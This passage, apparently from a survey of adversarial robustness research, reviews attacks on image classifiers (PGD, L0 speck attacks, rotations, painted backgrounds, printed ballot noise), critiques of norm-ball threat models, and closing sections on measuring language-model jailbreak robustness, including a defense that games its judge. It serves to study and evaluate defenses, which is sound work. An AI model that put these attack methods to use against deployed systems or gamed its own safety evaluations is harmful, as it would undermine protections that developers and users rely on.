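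| Attack, L2 radius 1.5 | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Accuracy of the MIT model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 13% | 88% |
| DeepFool, another gradient attack | 18% | 91% |
| Images built on a substitute network | 14% | 94% |
| Boundary Attack | 21% | 37% |
| Best attack for each image | 8% | 35% |

PGD does better than the Boundary Attack on the ordinary network but 51 points worse on the MIT model. Athalye and colleagues treat that kind of shortfall as one sign of broken gradients.

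The MIT model is still more accurate than the ordinary network under L2 attacks, 35% to 8%, but it does worse under L0 attacks, which limit the number of changed pixels. Schott and colleagues designed an L0 attack that adds black and white specks until the model errs, then restores pixels one at a time for as long as the model stays wrong. The attack needed to change a median of 4 pixels to fool the MIT model and 9 to fool the ordinary network. With 12 pixels allowed, the MIT model's accuracy was 0% and the ordinary network's was 19%.

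Schott and colleagues concluded that the model "overfits" the L∞ norm and does little better than an ordinary network that first rounds every pixel to black or white. The second claim is overstated. The median L∞ distance was 0.34 for both models, but at a radius of 0.3 the MIT model classified 88% of digits correctly and the rounding network 64%. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh also found the word "overfitting" somewhat unfair, because the model does what its designers trained it to do. The L2 and L0 attacks don't refute the MIT group's claim, which was about L∞ changes of up to 0.3.

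### Why PGD failed in L2 but not in L∞

Tramèr and Boneh explain the discrepancy with the thresholds that the MIT group had found in the network's first layer. In the copy that the challenge organizers had kept secret, the three working filters compute approximately

$$0.6\max(0,\,x-0.3), \qquad 1.34\max(0,\,x-0.3), \qquad 0.86\max(0,\,x-0.7)$$

for a pixel of brightness x. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1. An L∞ attacker with a radius of 0.3 can move a black pixel only within the range 0 to 0.3 and a white pixel only within 0.7 to 1, so almost none of these filters switches on or off. The loss is flat but smooth over the ball, and PGD can climb it.

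An L2 attacker can change single pixels much more. A perturbation of L2 length 1.4 can raise 12 black pixels to 0.4, just past the lower threshold. But the filters output zero for any pixel darker than 0.3, so their gradient at a black pixel is also zero, and the gradient PGD follows doesn't show which 12 pixels to change. If an attacker spread a length of 4.5 evenly over all 784 pixels, each would move by 0.16 and no threshold filter would respond. The Boundary Attack avoids the zero-gradient problem because it starts from an image that already fools the model and uses no gradients.

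The same network can therefore have honest gradients in one norm and masked gradients in another. Tramèr and Boneh confirmed this on networks of their own with the MIT design, attacking 1,000 digits at an L2 radius of 2:

| Trained against | PGD | Boundary Attack | Best L2 attack for each image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 11.0% | 31.0% | 8.5% |
| L∞ changes | 78.1% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| L2 changes | 74.7% | 81.7% | 71.8% |

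The L∞ network is barely more robust in L2 than a network with no defense, but someone who tested only with PGD would have picked it as the most robust. Adversarial training is also at risk, because the thresholds give a lower loss under L2 PGD than real robustness does. A network trained against L2 PGD could therefore have lowered its training loss further by masking its gradients. The L2-trained network happened not to do this, but networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained against all three norms together did.

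### Backgrounds, lines and a one-pixel shift

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) dropped the limit to small changes. They required only that an altered image clearly show the original digit, and tried two crude attacks on the MIT group's MNIST defense.

The first attack changes only the background. The foreground is every pixel within two steps, counted horizontally and vertically, of a pixel brighter than 0.7, and the attacker can change all other pixels in any way. The defense's accuracy under this attack was 0%. The second attack draws a straight line across the digit at a random angle and tries again if the model still classifies the digit correctly. It uses no knowledge of the model, and the median number of tries before an error was 6.

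Both attacks make changes that are large in every norm. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a ball big enough to include the altered backgrounds would also include images of other digits, so they expect better defenses within norm balls to help little against these attacks. According to their 2018 paper, Ian Goodfellow, who is one of the group, and his colleagues had meant norm-bounded examples as a toy problem and had hoped that its solution would extend to other problems, but the best solutions so far did not seem to.

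Unlike lines and painted backgrounds, a one-pixel shift is nearly invisible, but Gilmer and colleagues note that for most images it too is large in any Lp norm. For example, if a white vertical stroke 20 pixels tall on a black background moves one pixel to the right, the 20 pixels along its left edge go from 1 to 0, and the 20 just beyond its right edge go from 0 to 1.

| Norm | Size of the shift | Radius in common use on MNIST |
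| --- | --- | --- |
| L∞ | 1 | 0.3 |
| L2 | √40 ≈ 6.3 | 1.5 or 2 |
| L1 | 40 | 10 |
| L0 | 40 | 12 |

An Lp norm compares pixels at the same position in two images and ignores which pixels are neighbors, so scrambling both images in the same way would not change the distance between them. Shifting a sharp edge therefore counts as deleting it and creating another. Changing 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5, so a ball large enough to include this shift also includes other digits.

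### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) measured the effect of such changes in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. Three of the five researchers, including Mądry, had also worked on the 2017 models. The team let an attacker rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to 3 pixels in each direction, and tested both ordinary networks and L∞-trained networks similar to the MIT group's.

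| Test images | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, L∞-trained | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, L∞-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 99.31% | 98.65% | 92.62% | 80.21% |
| One random rotation and shift | 94.23% | 88.02% | 60.93% | 58.33% |
| Worst rotation | 70.98% | 72.03% | 24.71% | 20.98% |
| Worst shift | 89.80% | 34.13% | 66.17% | 59.02% |
| Worst combination | 26.02% | 1.20% | 2.80% | 6.02% |

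On CIFAR-10, L∞ training made little difference to how harmful rotations and shifts were. On MNIST, it left rotations about as harmful as before and made shifts far more harmful, so the L∞-trained network is the worse choice if digits may be crooked or off-center.

The accuracies in the table also depend on the attack. A rotation and a shift together have only three parameters, so Engstrom and colleagues could try 775 combinations per image and keep the worst. This full search reduced the accuracy of the L∞-trained MNIST network to 1.20%, while following the gradient of the loss with respect to the three parameters reduced it only to 81.23%. Taking the worst of ten random combinations was more effective than following the gradient, reducing accuracy to 51.18%. The loss over rotations and shifts has many local maxima and large flat regions where gradient methods get stuck, unlike the loss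 in the L∞ ball.

### A task where no classifier can resist both

Tramèr and Boneh prove that in a simple artificial task, a model that resists one kind of change cannot resist another. L∞ training might still have hurt performance on shifts by accident.

Each input in the task has a label y of +1 or −1 and two kinds of features. One strong feature, also +1 or −1, usually equals y. A large number d of weak features are random, each with a mean of yη and a standard deviation of 1. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.02, a single weak feature is almost useless for predicting y, but the sum of the weak features has the same sign as y about 98% of the time.

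An L∞ attacker with ε = 2η = 0.04 can shift every weak feature until together they look like the other class. An L1 attacker whose changes can total 2 can flip the strong feature instead. An input whose strong feature points to +1 and whose weak features point to −1 may therefore be a +1 input after the L∞ attack or a −1 input after the L1 attack. The two cases are statistically identical, so any answer that is right in one is wrong in the other. A classifier's accuracies under the two attacks thus add up to at most 100%, which is no better than always answering +1.

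Tramèr and Boneh prove nearly the same result for L∞ changes and small rotations and shifts, because an attacker can hide the strong feature by moving it among the weak ones. They caution that such tasks are much simpler than real data. The proof shows that the conflict is possible, but experiments are needed to determine whether it occurs in photographs and how severe it is.

### Training on several norms

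The formula behind the 2017 models works with any set of allowed changes, so the obvious remedy is to use a larger set. Tramèr and Boneh attacked each training image in several norms and trained on the result with the highest loss.

Their MNIST networks, each trained against one type of attack, correctly classified 91.1% of digits under L∞ attacks of size 0.3, 78.5% under L1 attacks of size 10 and 71.8% under L2 attacks of size 2. If there were no trade-off between the three, a single network could withstand all of them on up to 71.8% of digits. The network they trained against all three did so on 52.4%.

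In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) improved on this method by merging the attacks. At every step, their version computes one move for each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. They tested on 1,000 images from each dataset, at radii of 0.3 (L∞), 2 (L2) and 10 (L1) for MNIST and 0.03, 0.5 and 12 for CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | All three |
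| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, L∞ only | 99.1% | 90.3% | 13.6% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| MNIST, all three | 98.3% | 62.7% | 67.9% | 65.0% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| CIFAR-10, all three | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Training against all three norms lowers L∞ accuracy by almost 28 points on MNIST but by less than 3 on CIFAR-10, where it also lowers clean accuracy by about 2 points. The CIFAR-10 result looks like a good tradeoff for someone who doesn't know which norm an attacker will use. It looks less favorable next to L2-only training, which produces a network with 9 points higher clean accuracy.

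On CIFAR-10, robustness partly carries over between norms. The L∞ network scores 57.3% in L2, close to the 61.6% of the network trained for L2, but it does badly in L1. The MNIST model is thus an extreme case, probably because thresholds work so well on black-and-white images. It isn't unique, though, since Gowal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model also ranked low outside L∞.

A network that withstands each kind of change separately may still fail when an attacker mixes them. Tramèr and Boneh combined a rotation and shift with an L∞ change, weakening each so that the fractions of their full budgets added up to one. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 83.8% when the attacker had to pick one kind of change to 62.6% when the attacker could mix them. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 65.7% to 56.0%.

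An attacker gains much less by mixing two norms, and gains nothing against a linear classifier. In the earlier example with weights (3, −4), a full L∞ change lowers the margin by 0.7 and a full L2 change by 0.5. Combining half of each lowers it by 0.6, so the attacker does better with L∞ alone. On a CIFAR-10 network, mixing L∞ and L1 changes lowered accuracy by only 3 points.

Longer lists of changes also take more computation. Tramèr and Boneh's method runs a separate attack for every kind of change on the list, and Maini and colleagues' method computes a separate move for each kind at every step. Neither method provides assurance about changes that are not on the list.

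### Distances closer to human vision

Another approach replaces the norm with a distance meant to match what people see. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses LPIPS, which compares a trained network's internal responses to two images instead of comparing their pixels. The allowed set is every image within a given LPIPS distance of the original. The paper reports that this set closely approximates the set of all changes that fool a model but are invisible to people, and that training on it also protects against kinds of attack not included in training.

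A perceptual distance handles the one-pixel shift better than any Lp norm, since a good one should rate the shift as small. But a perfect perceptual distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier, and an attacker may also be able to fool the network that measures the distance. A set of imperceptible changes also excludes Gilmer and colleagues' lines and painted backgrounds, which anyone can see but which leave the digit readable.

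### Necessary but not sufficient

Defenders of norm balls, such as Mangal and colleagues, usually reply that resistance to small norm-bounded changes is necessary but not sufficient. This reply depends on an assumption about the attacker.

Let A be the set of images a real attacker could produce from x, and B the norm ball around x. A model is safe if it answers correctly everywhere in A. If B lies entirely inside A, a safe model must also be correct everywhere in B, and robustness in the ball is indeed necessary. If some part of B lies outside A, a model can be wrong there and still be perfectly safe, because the attacker can't produce those images. (The argument also needs every image in B to keep its label, which fails for many digits at the larger radii.)

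The assumption holds for someone who uploads image files to a website that automatically blocks forbidden pictures. A file can contain any pixel values, so the uploader can submit any image within 8/255 of the original. A filter that misclassifies one of these images has a real weakness, at least if the uploader can find that image without the filter's weights and before the site closes the account. The filter needs to be robust within this ball, but that may offer little protection on its own, because the same person could paint over the background or draw a line.

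Robustness to L∞ changes is not a minimum requirement when the attacker feeds paper forms into a machine that reads handwritten digits, and can tilt or misplace the sheet but can't control single pixels. Tramèr and Boneh trained one MNIST network on rotations and shifts and another on L∞ changes. The first classified 94.6% of digits correctly under the worst rotation and shift they found, but 0.0% under L∞ changes of up to 0.3. The second classified 91.4% correctly under the same L∞ changes and 0.2% under rotations and shifts. The first network is clearly the better choice for this machine, even though it fails the L∞ test completely.

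Mądry and colleagues had made a different claim, that robustness against well-defined classes of attack is "an important stepping stone" to fully resistant models. This has held up rather well for their method. Engstrom and colleagues put rotations and shifts into the same worst-case formula, using the worst of ten random tries in place of PGD, and trained new networks on the results. Accuracy under the full search rose from 26% to 97% on MNIST and from 3% to 69% on CIFAR-10. They had to choose this new set of changes and train for it because the L∞-trained networks had almost no protection against rotations and shifts.

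## The 2018 security critique and the contest without norm bounds

Whether a model has to be robust inside a norm ball depends on what a real attacker can do. In July 2018 Gilmer and colleagues argued that researchers working on defenses had mostly skipped this question. They counted well over fifty papers in which the attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data and may change it by at most ε in some Lp norm. Many of these papers cited security as their motivation. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real security problem that fits this setup, and they urged researchers either to study attackers who plausibly exist or to stop presenting the work as security.

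### Five kinds of attacker

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) sorts attackers by the inputs they can submit. Some have to start from an input they didn't choose, while others can build one from scratch.

| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, changed so that people can't tell | None found |
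| Content-preserving change | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | Banned visitors in disguise passing a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required message or function | Spam and malware |
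| No constraint | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

In the boxing example, the viewers want the attacker to succeed, so they will put up with cropping, a wide border or a recording of someone's television. Pirates already use such tricks. Image spammers have no original to stay close to, since they compose the whole picture to get past the filter. Malware authors can rewrite their code however they like as long as it still works.

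A small Lp ball most closely matches the first row, which is the only one without an example. Gilmer and colleagues accept that attackers often benefit from being hard to notice, because they can deny what they did or use the same trick for longer. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one, or start from a different input. So even if attackers prefer invisible changes, a defense can't assume they will use only those.

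The usual rules also have the defender build one model that must withstand every later attack. Spam filtering is instead a repeated game, in which the defender can retrain on last week's spam. A social media site may ban an account after its first forbidden upload, so it may be too pessimistic to assume an attacker there with unlimited tries and full knowledge of the model.

### Knocking over the stop sign

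Papers on defenses often mention an attacker who alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wanted to cause crashes at an intersection would not be limited to faint changes. This person could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it over.

Knocking over a road sign requires no knowledge of machine learning, and it works against every model, in any light and from any angle. A subtle pattern on the sign takes expertise to design and may not work on the car's actual software. Signs also blow over in the wind, and pedestrians wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them, so the designers already have to keep the car safe when its sign detector is wrong.

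Other popular examples have the same problem. Special glasses might fool a face-recognition system at a checkpoint, but a good prosthetic disguise would fool the guard as well. A license plate that confuses an automated reader only sends the photograph to a human reviewer, whereas a spray that overexposes the photograph makes the plate unreadable to both.

These arguments are about what attackers would prefer and include no data on what attackers actually do. Gilmer and colleagues call their own scenarios sketches, and they may undervalue subtlety in the stop-sign case, since someone will soon report a fallen sign, while a faint pattern could stay up for months. Still, a paper that claims to improve security should explain why its attacker would choose the harder method.

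### An attack that changes nothing

The "test set attack" is the simplest attack Gilmer and colleagues consider. The attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs and waits for the model to get one wrong. The usual rules allow this because a change of size zero lies inside every norm ball.

The attack succeeds at the model's error rate on clean inputs, so any defense that lowers clean accuracy makes the attack easier. For example, the MIT group's wide CIFAR-10 network had 95.2% clean accuracy after standard training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Someone submitting random test images would need about 21 tries on average to find an error in the standard network but only about 8 in the adversarially trained one, even though the latter is far more robust to PGD.

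Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a defense that raises test error should be assumed to make a system less secure. They reason that a model with errors in a larger part of the input space should be easier to attack. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagrees in a subsection of his own. He argues that the volume of errors usually doesn't matter, and that security depends more on whether errors are easy to find, whether they occur reliably, and whether the same input fools many models. The one-step attack picks a single point for each image, so its points have no volume, yet an undefended network misclassifies nearly all of them.

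Goodfellow seems right about the number of errors an attacker can cause. An attacker who relies on test set errors is limited to images the model already gets wrong, while an attacker with PGD can usually make the model misclassify a chosen image. But his argument doesn't show that errors on unmodified images are harmless, and he doesn't claim that it does. He recommends estimating how often attackers will be present and choosing the model accordingly.

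### Attackers present 7.1% of the time

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) had made such a comparison in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Their defense trains a network on images and their adversarial copies, and penalizes differences between the logits for each image and its copy. They reported that on ImageNet, at an L∞ radius of 16/255, it raised accuracy from 0.7% to 27.9% under attacks that aimed for a particular wrong class, with 72% accuracy on clean images.

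If a share p of all inputs comes from attackers, a model's overall accuracy is

$$(1-p)\cdot\text{clean accuracy} + p\cdot\text{accuracy under attack}$$

The defense gains 27.2 points of accuracy on attacked inputs and loses some on clean ones. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a graph from the logit pairing work in which the two effects cancel when 7.1% of inputs are attacked. This implies a loss of about 2.1 points on clean inputs, because 0.071 × 27.2 ≈ 0.929 × 2.1. The defense therefore lowers overall accuracy by about 1.8 points if attackers send 1% of the inputs, and raises it by about 3.8 points if they send 20%.

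The graph includes a third network, which Kannan and colleagues trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images without the logit penalty. It had better clean accuracy than the logit pairing network and did better under attack than the undefended one, but it was not the best choice at any p. Its accuracy under attack was only 3.9%, so wherever attackers were common enough to justify a defense, logit pairing improved accuracy more.

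The 7.1% depends on the 27.9%, which came from attacks of at most ten steps. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on a model the designers had released, and accuracy fell to 0.6% within the same norm ball. The designers acknowledged the result but said their published figures came from other, unreleased models.

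If the defense gained only 0.6 points under attack and still lost 2.1 on clean images, attackers would have to send about 78% of the inputs before the defense improved overall accuracy. This calculation mixes figures from different models, so it is only an illustration, but a weak attack clearly distorts the comparison in the defense's favor. The formula also treats all errors as equally bad, which a spam filter's designers wouldn't accept, because losing an important email is worse than letting an advertisement through.

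### A toy problem with easy grading

According to Gilmer and colleagues, the rules grew out of work that had no security purpose. Szegedy and colleagues had reported vulnerability to small adversarial changes as a surprising property of neural networks. In 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy turned this observation into a score, the error rate within a norm ball.

The norm ball made evaluation easy. If every point in the ball keeps the original image's label, a program can grade any number of altered images without a person checking them. According to Gilmer and colleagues, easy evaluation was the purpose of the 2014 toy problem.

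Goodfellow is an author of both papers, so this account is first-hand, though it comes four years after the event. The logit pairing paper, from a few months earlier, supports it. Kannan and colleagues describe the L∞ attacker as "a simplified task chosen because it is more amenable to benchmark evaluations". They add that realistic attackers would probably use methods that norm balls don't describe well, and that their defense isn't enough to secure a real system.

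By mid-2018, the hope that a solution to the toy problem would carry over to harder problems had faded. Evaluation was also hard. Every point in the norm ball is assumed to have the original input's label, but finding the point where the model does worst is still difficult. Three papers by Carlini, Wagner and others had by then shown that 18 defenses were weaker than reported.

Defenders of the convention have other reasons for it. Goodfellow adds in a footnote that small-norm research can be useful basic research if it reveals something fundamental about deep networks, and that it may matter for security later. Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Mądry, give two more reasons in their 2019 evaluation guidelines. The first is that random tests can miss rare failures, so deliberately searching for the worst case gives a better idea of how badly a system could fail by accident.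 The second is that networks match people on many ordinary image tasks but fail after changes that people barely notice, and closing that gap would be progress even if nobody ever attacked a classifier.

Gilmer and colleagues largely accept this. They suggest presenting such defenses as contributions to machine learning, because errors are worth removing whoever finds them. But they reject the inference that a better Lp score means a more secure system. The non-security reasons aren't specific to Lp balls, though. For a camera that may be mounted crooked, the worst rotation is a more natural worst case than the worst L∞ pattern.

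They prefer less ambitious tests for security, in which researchers would collect families of changes that preserve an image's content, train on some families and test on the others. This avoids the intractable search for a worst point, but it doesn't measure what a determined attacker could find. They also point to protections outside the classifier. For example, a voice assistant can announce every command it receives so that users notice hidden ones.

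### Birds and bicycles

Two months later, in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), another group including Brown, Carlini and Goodfellow proposed a contest that kept the determined attacker but dropped the norm bound. The task was to tell whether a picture shows a bird or a bicycle. They wanted a task that people can do reliably on any image, that networks already do perfectly on ordinary photographs, and that nobody could solve with a hand-written program.

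The proposed rules were:

1. A defender submits a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and publishes its code and weights.
2. To qualify, the model must classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images correctly, so it can't simply abstain on everything. It must also withstand every attack image that anyone has submitted so far.
3. Attackers submit any images they like, up to ten a day for each team.
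4. At least three people judge each image. It counts only if all of them are certain that it shows one of the two objects and not the other. The object must be complete, unobstructed and large in the frame, and can't be a toy or a drawing.
5. If the model gives a valid image the wrong label even once, the attacker wins. Abstaining is always safe.
6. The first defense to survive 90 days as an official target wins half the prize money. Attackers share the other half.

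A defender who thought an image was ambiguous could appeal to a review board.

Human judges now determine the correct label, as the norm ball did before. An attacker can therefore rotate an image, repaint its background or photograph a new bicycle. The judges also prevent the error that affected the certified digit classifier, since an image that no longer clearly shows its original object either gets a new label or doesn't count. A single picture can still refute a robustness claim made under these rules.

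The contest's evaluation is slower and less detailed than a norm-bounded one. PGD can test thousands of altered images in the time it takes three people to look at one. The pass-or-fail rule also obscures progress, because a model with one error in a billion images loses just as a model that fails constantly does, while RobustBench's percentages would show the difference between them.

Before the contest, the organizers ran a warm-up with fixed attacks, two of them norm-bounded and one a search over rotations and shifts. They warned that fixed attacks invite uninteresting solutions, and built one as an example. This defense added random noise to each image and rounded the model's outputs to 0 or 1, which hid the information both norm-bounded attacks needed and stopped them completely.

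The contest's *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* page on GitHub lists the warm-up scores, for which each model could skip 20% of the images. An ordinary network scored 92.2% on rotated and shifted images, 1.6% on the L∞ attack and 4.0% on the L2 attack. In December 2019, an entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato scored 100% on every test.

The main contest apparently never began, so nobody knows whether any model could have lasted 90 days. The organizers' page gives no reason, and still says that they are checking that entry and preparing to launch. The code was last changed in September 2020, according to the *unrestricted-adversarial-examples* listing on Good First Issue, a directory of open-source projects. By contrast, the MIT group's challenge, which a program could score, took entries for almost five years.

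### What attackers do in practice

Gilmer and colleagues had reasoned about attackers' preferences. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence of how attackers behave. The group included researchers at Meta and at security companies. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients.

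They then asked a security company for data from its deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human experts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the others, Apruzzese and colleagues found evasion techniques known for decades.

This is useful evidence about common attacks but weak evidence about rare, skillful ones. If an attacker optimized a page well, the detector would confidently classify it as harmless, so it would never appear among the uncertain cases. An incident database likewise contains only what somebody noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in slides presenting the work, where they ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

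Their stronger point is that attacking a deployed system takes more work than fooling one network. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The outer layers block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning layer at the bottom. The system also delays its verdict, so an attacker can't easily tell which attempt worked.

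Researchers usually measure how hard an attack is by counting queries, which leaves out human work. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their own expertise. Of 88 papers on attacks and defenses at the top security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money.

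The point about gradients is separate from the point about norms, because an attacker can stay inside a norm ball without computing a gradient, as Square Attack does. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best instead of following gradients. Even that may be unrealistic in some settings. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that outsiders can't normally query a network intrusion detector and, citing Apruzzese and colleagues, that there is no concrete case of a gradient-based intrusion.

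### Norm-bounded changes on paper ballots

Voting is perhaps the best match so far for the example Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) imagine an attacker who controls a ballot printer and adds noise to the blank bubble beside candidate A. The noise has to be faint because voters will look at the ballot. The attacker also can't choose the starting image, which is always a blank bubble.

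If the noise makes a classifier read the bubble as filled, a voter who skips the race gives A a vote. A voter who chooses B appears to have marked both candidates, and in the worst case officials discard that vote. A voter who chooses A covers the noise with ink. Let p_B be B's share of the ballots and Δ B's lead. Then the attacker draws level, on average, by tampering with a fraction

$$p_c = \frac{\Delta}{1+\Delta-p_B}$$

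of the ballots. If B would win by 50% to 48%, with 2% left blank, this comes to 0.02/0.52, or just under 4%, provided the noise always works.

The threat is hypothetical, because machine learning has been proposed for American elections but not yet fully integrated into them (Acharya, Barnett and colleagues, 2026, *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*). A hand count would also expose the attack, since people would see the bubbles as blank.

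Kamal and colleagues chose their radii by having six election security experts look at printed examples and vote on which changes were imperceptible. For 40 × 50 grayscale images, the votes gave radii of 16/255 in L∞, 2 in L2, 20 in L1 and a single pixel in L0. No test of this kind ever supported the standard radii for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

They then printed and scanned 144,000 altered bubbles. The table gives accuracy at those radii, first on the digital images and then after printing.

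| Classifier | L∞, digital | L∞, printed | L2, digital | L2, printed | L1, digital | L1, printed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear model | 50.0% | 58.3% | 50.0% | 55.2% | 50.0% | 60.3% |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 94.6% | 50.0% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-20 | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% | 97.1% |
| CaiT, a transformer | 50.0% | 54.0% | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.9% | 50.1% |

Half the test images were blank bubbles and half were filled. A score near 50% often means the attack worked on every blank bubble and no filled one, which is all this attacker needs.

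ResNet-20 looked like the worst choice on digital images, because all three attacks fooled it every time, but it was the best of the four classifiers on printed images. L1 changes survived printing best on three of the classifiers and L2 changes on the linear one, although researchers test L∞ most often. One-pixel changes had little or no effect once printed.

Acharya and colleagues gave the attacker less knowledge. Their attacker can only query the classifier, or train a substitute network and hope that adversarial examples made for the substitute also fool the classifier. Square Attack cut ResNet-20's accuracy to 0.4% on digital images, but the network classified every image correctly after the images were printed. Four of the eight classifiers withstood all five query-based attacks on printed images.

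The L1 transfer attack was the exception. It reduced ResNet-20 to 60.4% on paper, far below the 97.1% that Kamal and colleagues had measured with full access to the weights of a nearly identical network. A better-informed attacker should never do worse, so the white-box figure for printed ballots was probably too high. A likely explanation is that Acharya and colleagues trained their substitute on scanned images, while the white-box attack worked on digital images and didn't account for the printer.

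## Language models: stating robustness without a norm ball

The ballot studies could use norm balls because their attacker always starts from the same blank bubble and has to keep the change faint. Someone typing to a chatbot has no original input to stay close to and often doesn't need to hide the attack. Most robustness claims about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, concern jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get output the developer trained the model to refuse. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer.

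### Why text resists a norm ball

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Tokens have no equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter. Researchers can still define a ball by counting changed words, much as L0 counts changed pixels. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a ten-word sentence has about 500,000 neighbors that differ in one word. A program could run a small classifier on all of them, but over 100 billion sentences differ in two words.

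The bigger problem is that neighbors can differ in meaning. "The drug is safe" and "The drug is unsafe" differ by one word, so a classifier that must give both the same answer will be wrong about one of them. Text has this problem even at the smallest possible radius, whereas digits had it at large radii.

With a chatbot, the ball also loses its center. The correct label for a picture depends on the picture, so an attacker who replaces a cat with a dog achieves nothing if the classifier then says "dog". But a developer who doesn't want a model to explain how to build a bomb doesn't want it to do so in reply to any prompt. For a harmful goal g, the natural requirement is

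$$J(f(x), g) = 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } x$$

where f(x) is the model's reply and J is a judge that outputs 1 if the reply achieves the goal. The worst case now ranges over everything a person could type, and J has to recognize harm in free text.

### Two claims compared

OpenAI stated in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for an earlier model. The table compares this claim with a typical one about image models.

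| Part of the claim | "50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, L∞, ε = 8/255, white-box" | "Refuses 91.5% of requests" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test inputs | 10,000 public images | The company's own set |
| Attacker's goal | Any wrong label | Disallowed help; the boundary is undefined |
| Allowed inputs | Within 8/255 of the original | Undefined |
| Attacker's knowledge | Everything about the model | Undefined |
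| Number of attempts | No limit, since the worst point counts | Undefined |
| Scoring | Compare the output with the known label | Undefined |
| What would refute it | Errors inside the balls of more than half the images | Undefined |

A developer can fill in many of these entries elsewhere, and OpenAI's system card, the safety report published with the model, describes several tests in more detail. But no entry defines the full set of attacks the claim covers, which is what ε does for a norm-bounded claim. The 91.5% figure applies to one set of prompts, so a better attack found later wouldn't contradict it.

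### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr argue that research on attacks and defenses has moved to problems that are less clearly defined than norm-bounded ones and harder to solve and evaluate. Carlini and Tramèr had helped break many of the image defenses. The group had seen how slowly the field progressed even when everyone agreed on what counted as a break.

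Jailbreaks are one of their case studies. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so early studies searched replies for fixed phrases, and later ones mostly ask another language model to judge the replies. Researchers also almost never limit the prompt. If any prompt is allowed, an attack can succeed by including the harmful text and asking the model to repeat it, which reveals nothing new.

Without a definition of harm, an attack has no exact loss to maximize. Researchers use substitutes, such as the probability that the reply begins by agreeing to help, but a reply can begin that way and contain nothing harmful. Gradients are also less useful because text can't be changed by a small step along them. Rando and colleagues report that human experts still found stronger attacks than programs did. Language model researchers therefore had no counterpart to PGD, which image researchers had used for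 both training and testing.

Evaluation depends on the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded. Some judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply is useless to the attacker. A defense can also score well by resembling the judge. In the extreme case, it runs the same judge on its own replies and blocks whatever the judge would flag, which guarantees a perfect score. Companies also update their models without notice, so another group may be unable to repeat a test on the same system.

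The group published a longer version at a 2026 conference under a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. The title goes further than the argument, because if nobody can measure worst-case robustness reliably, nobody can show that it has stopped improving either. The group also accepts that newer models may well be harder to attack on average.

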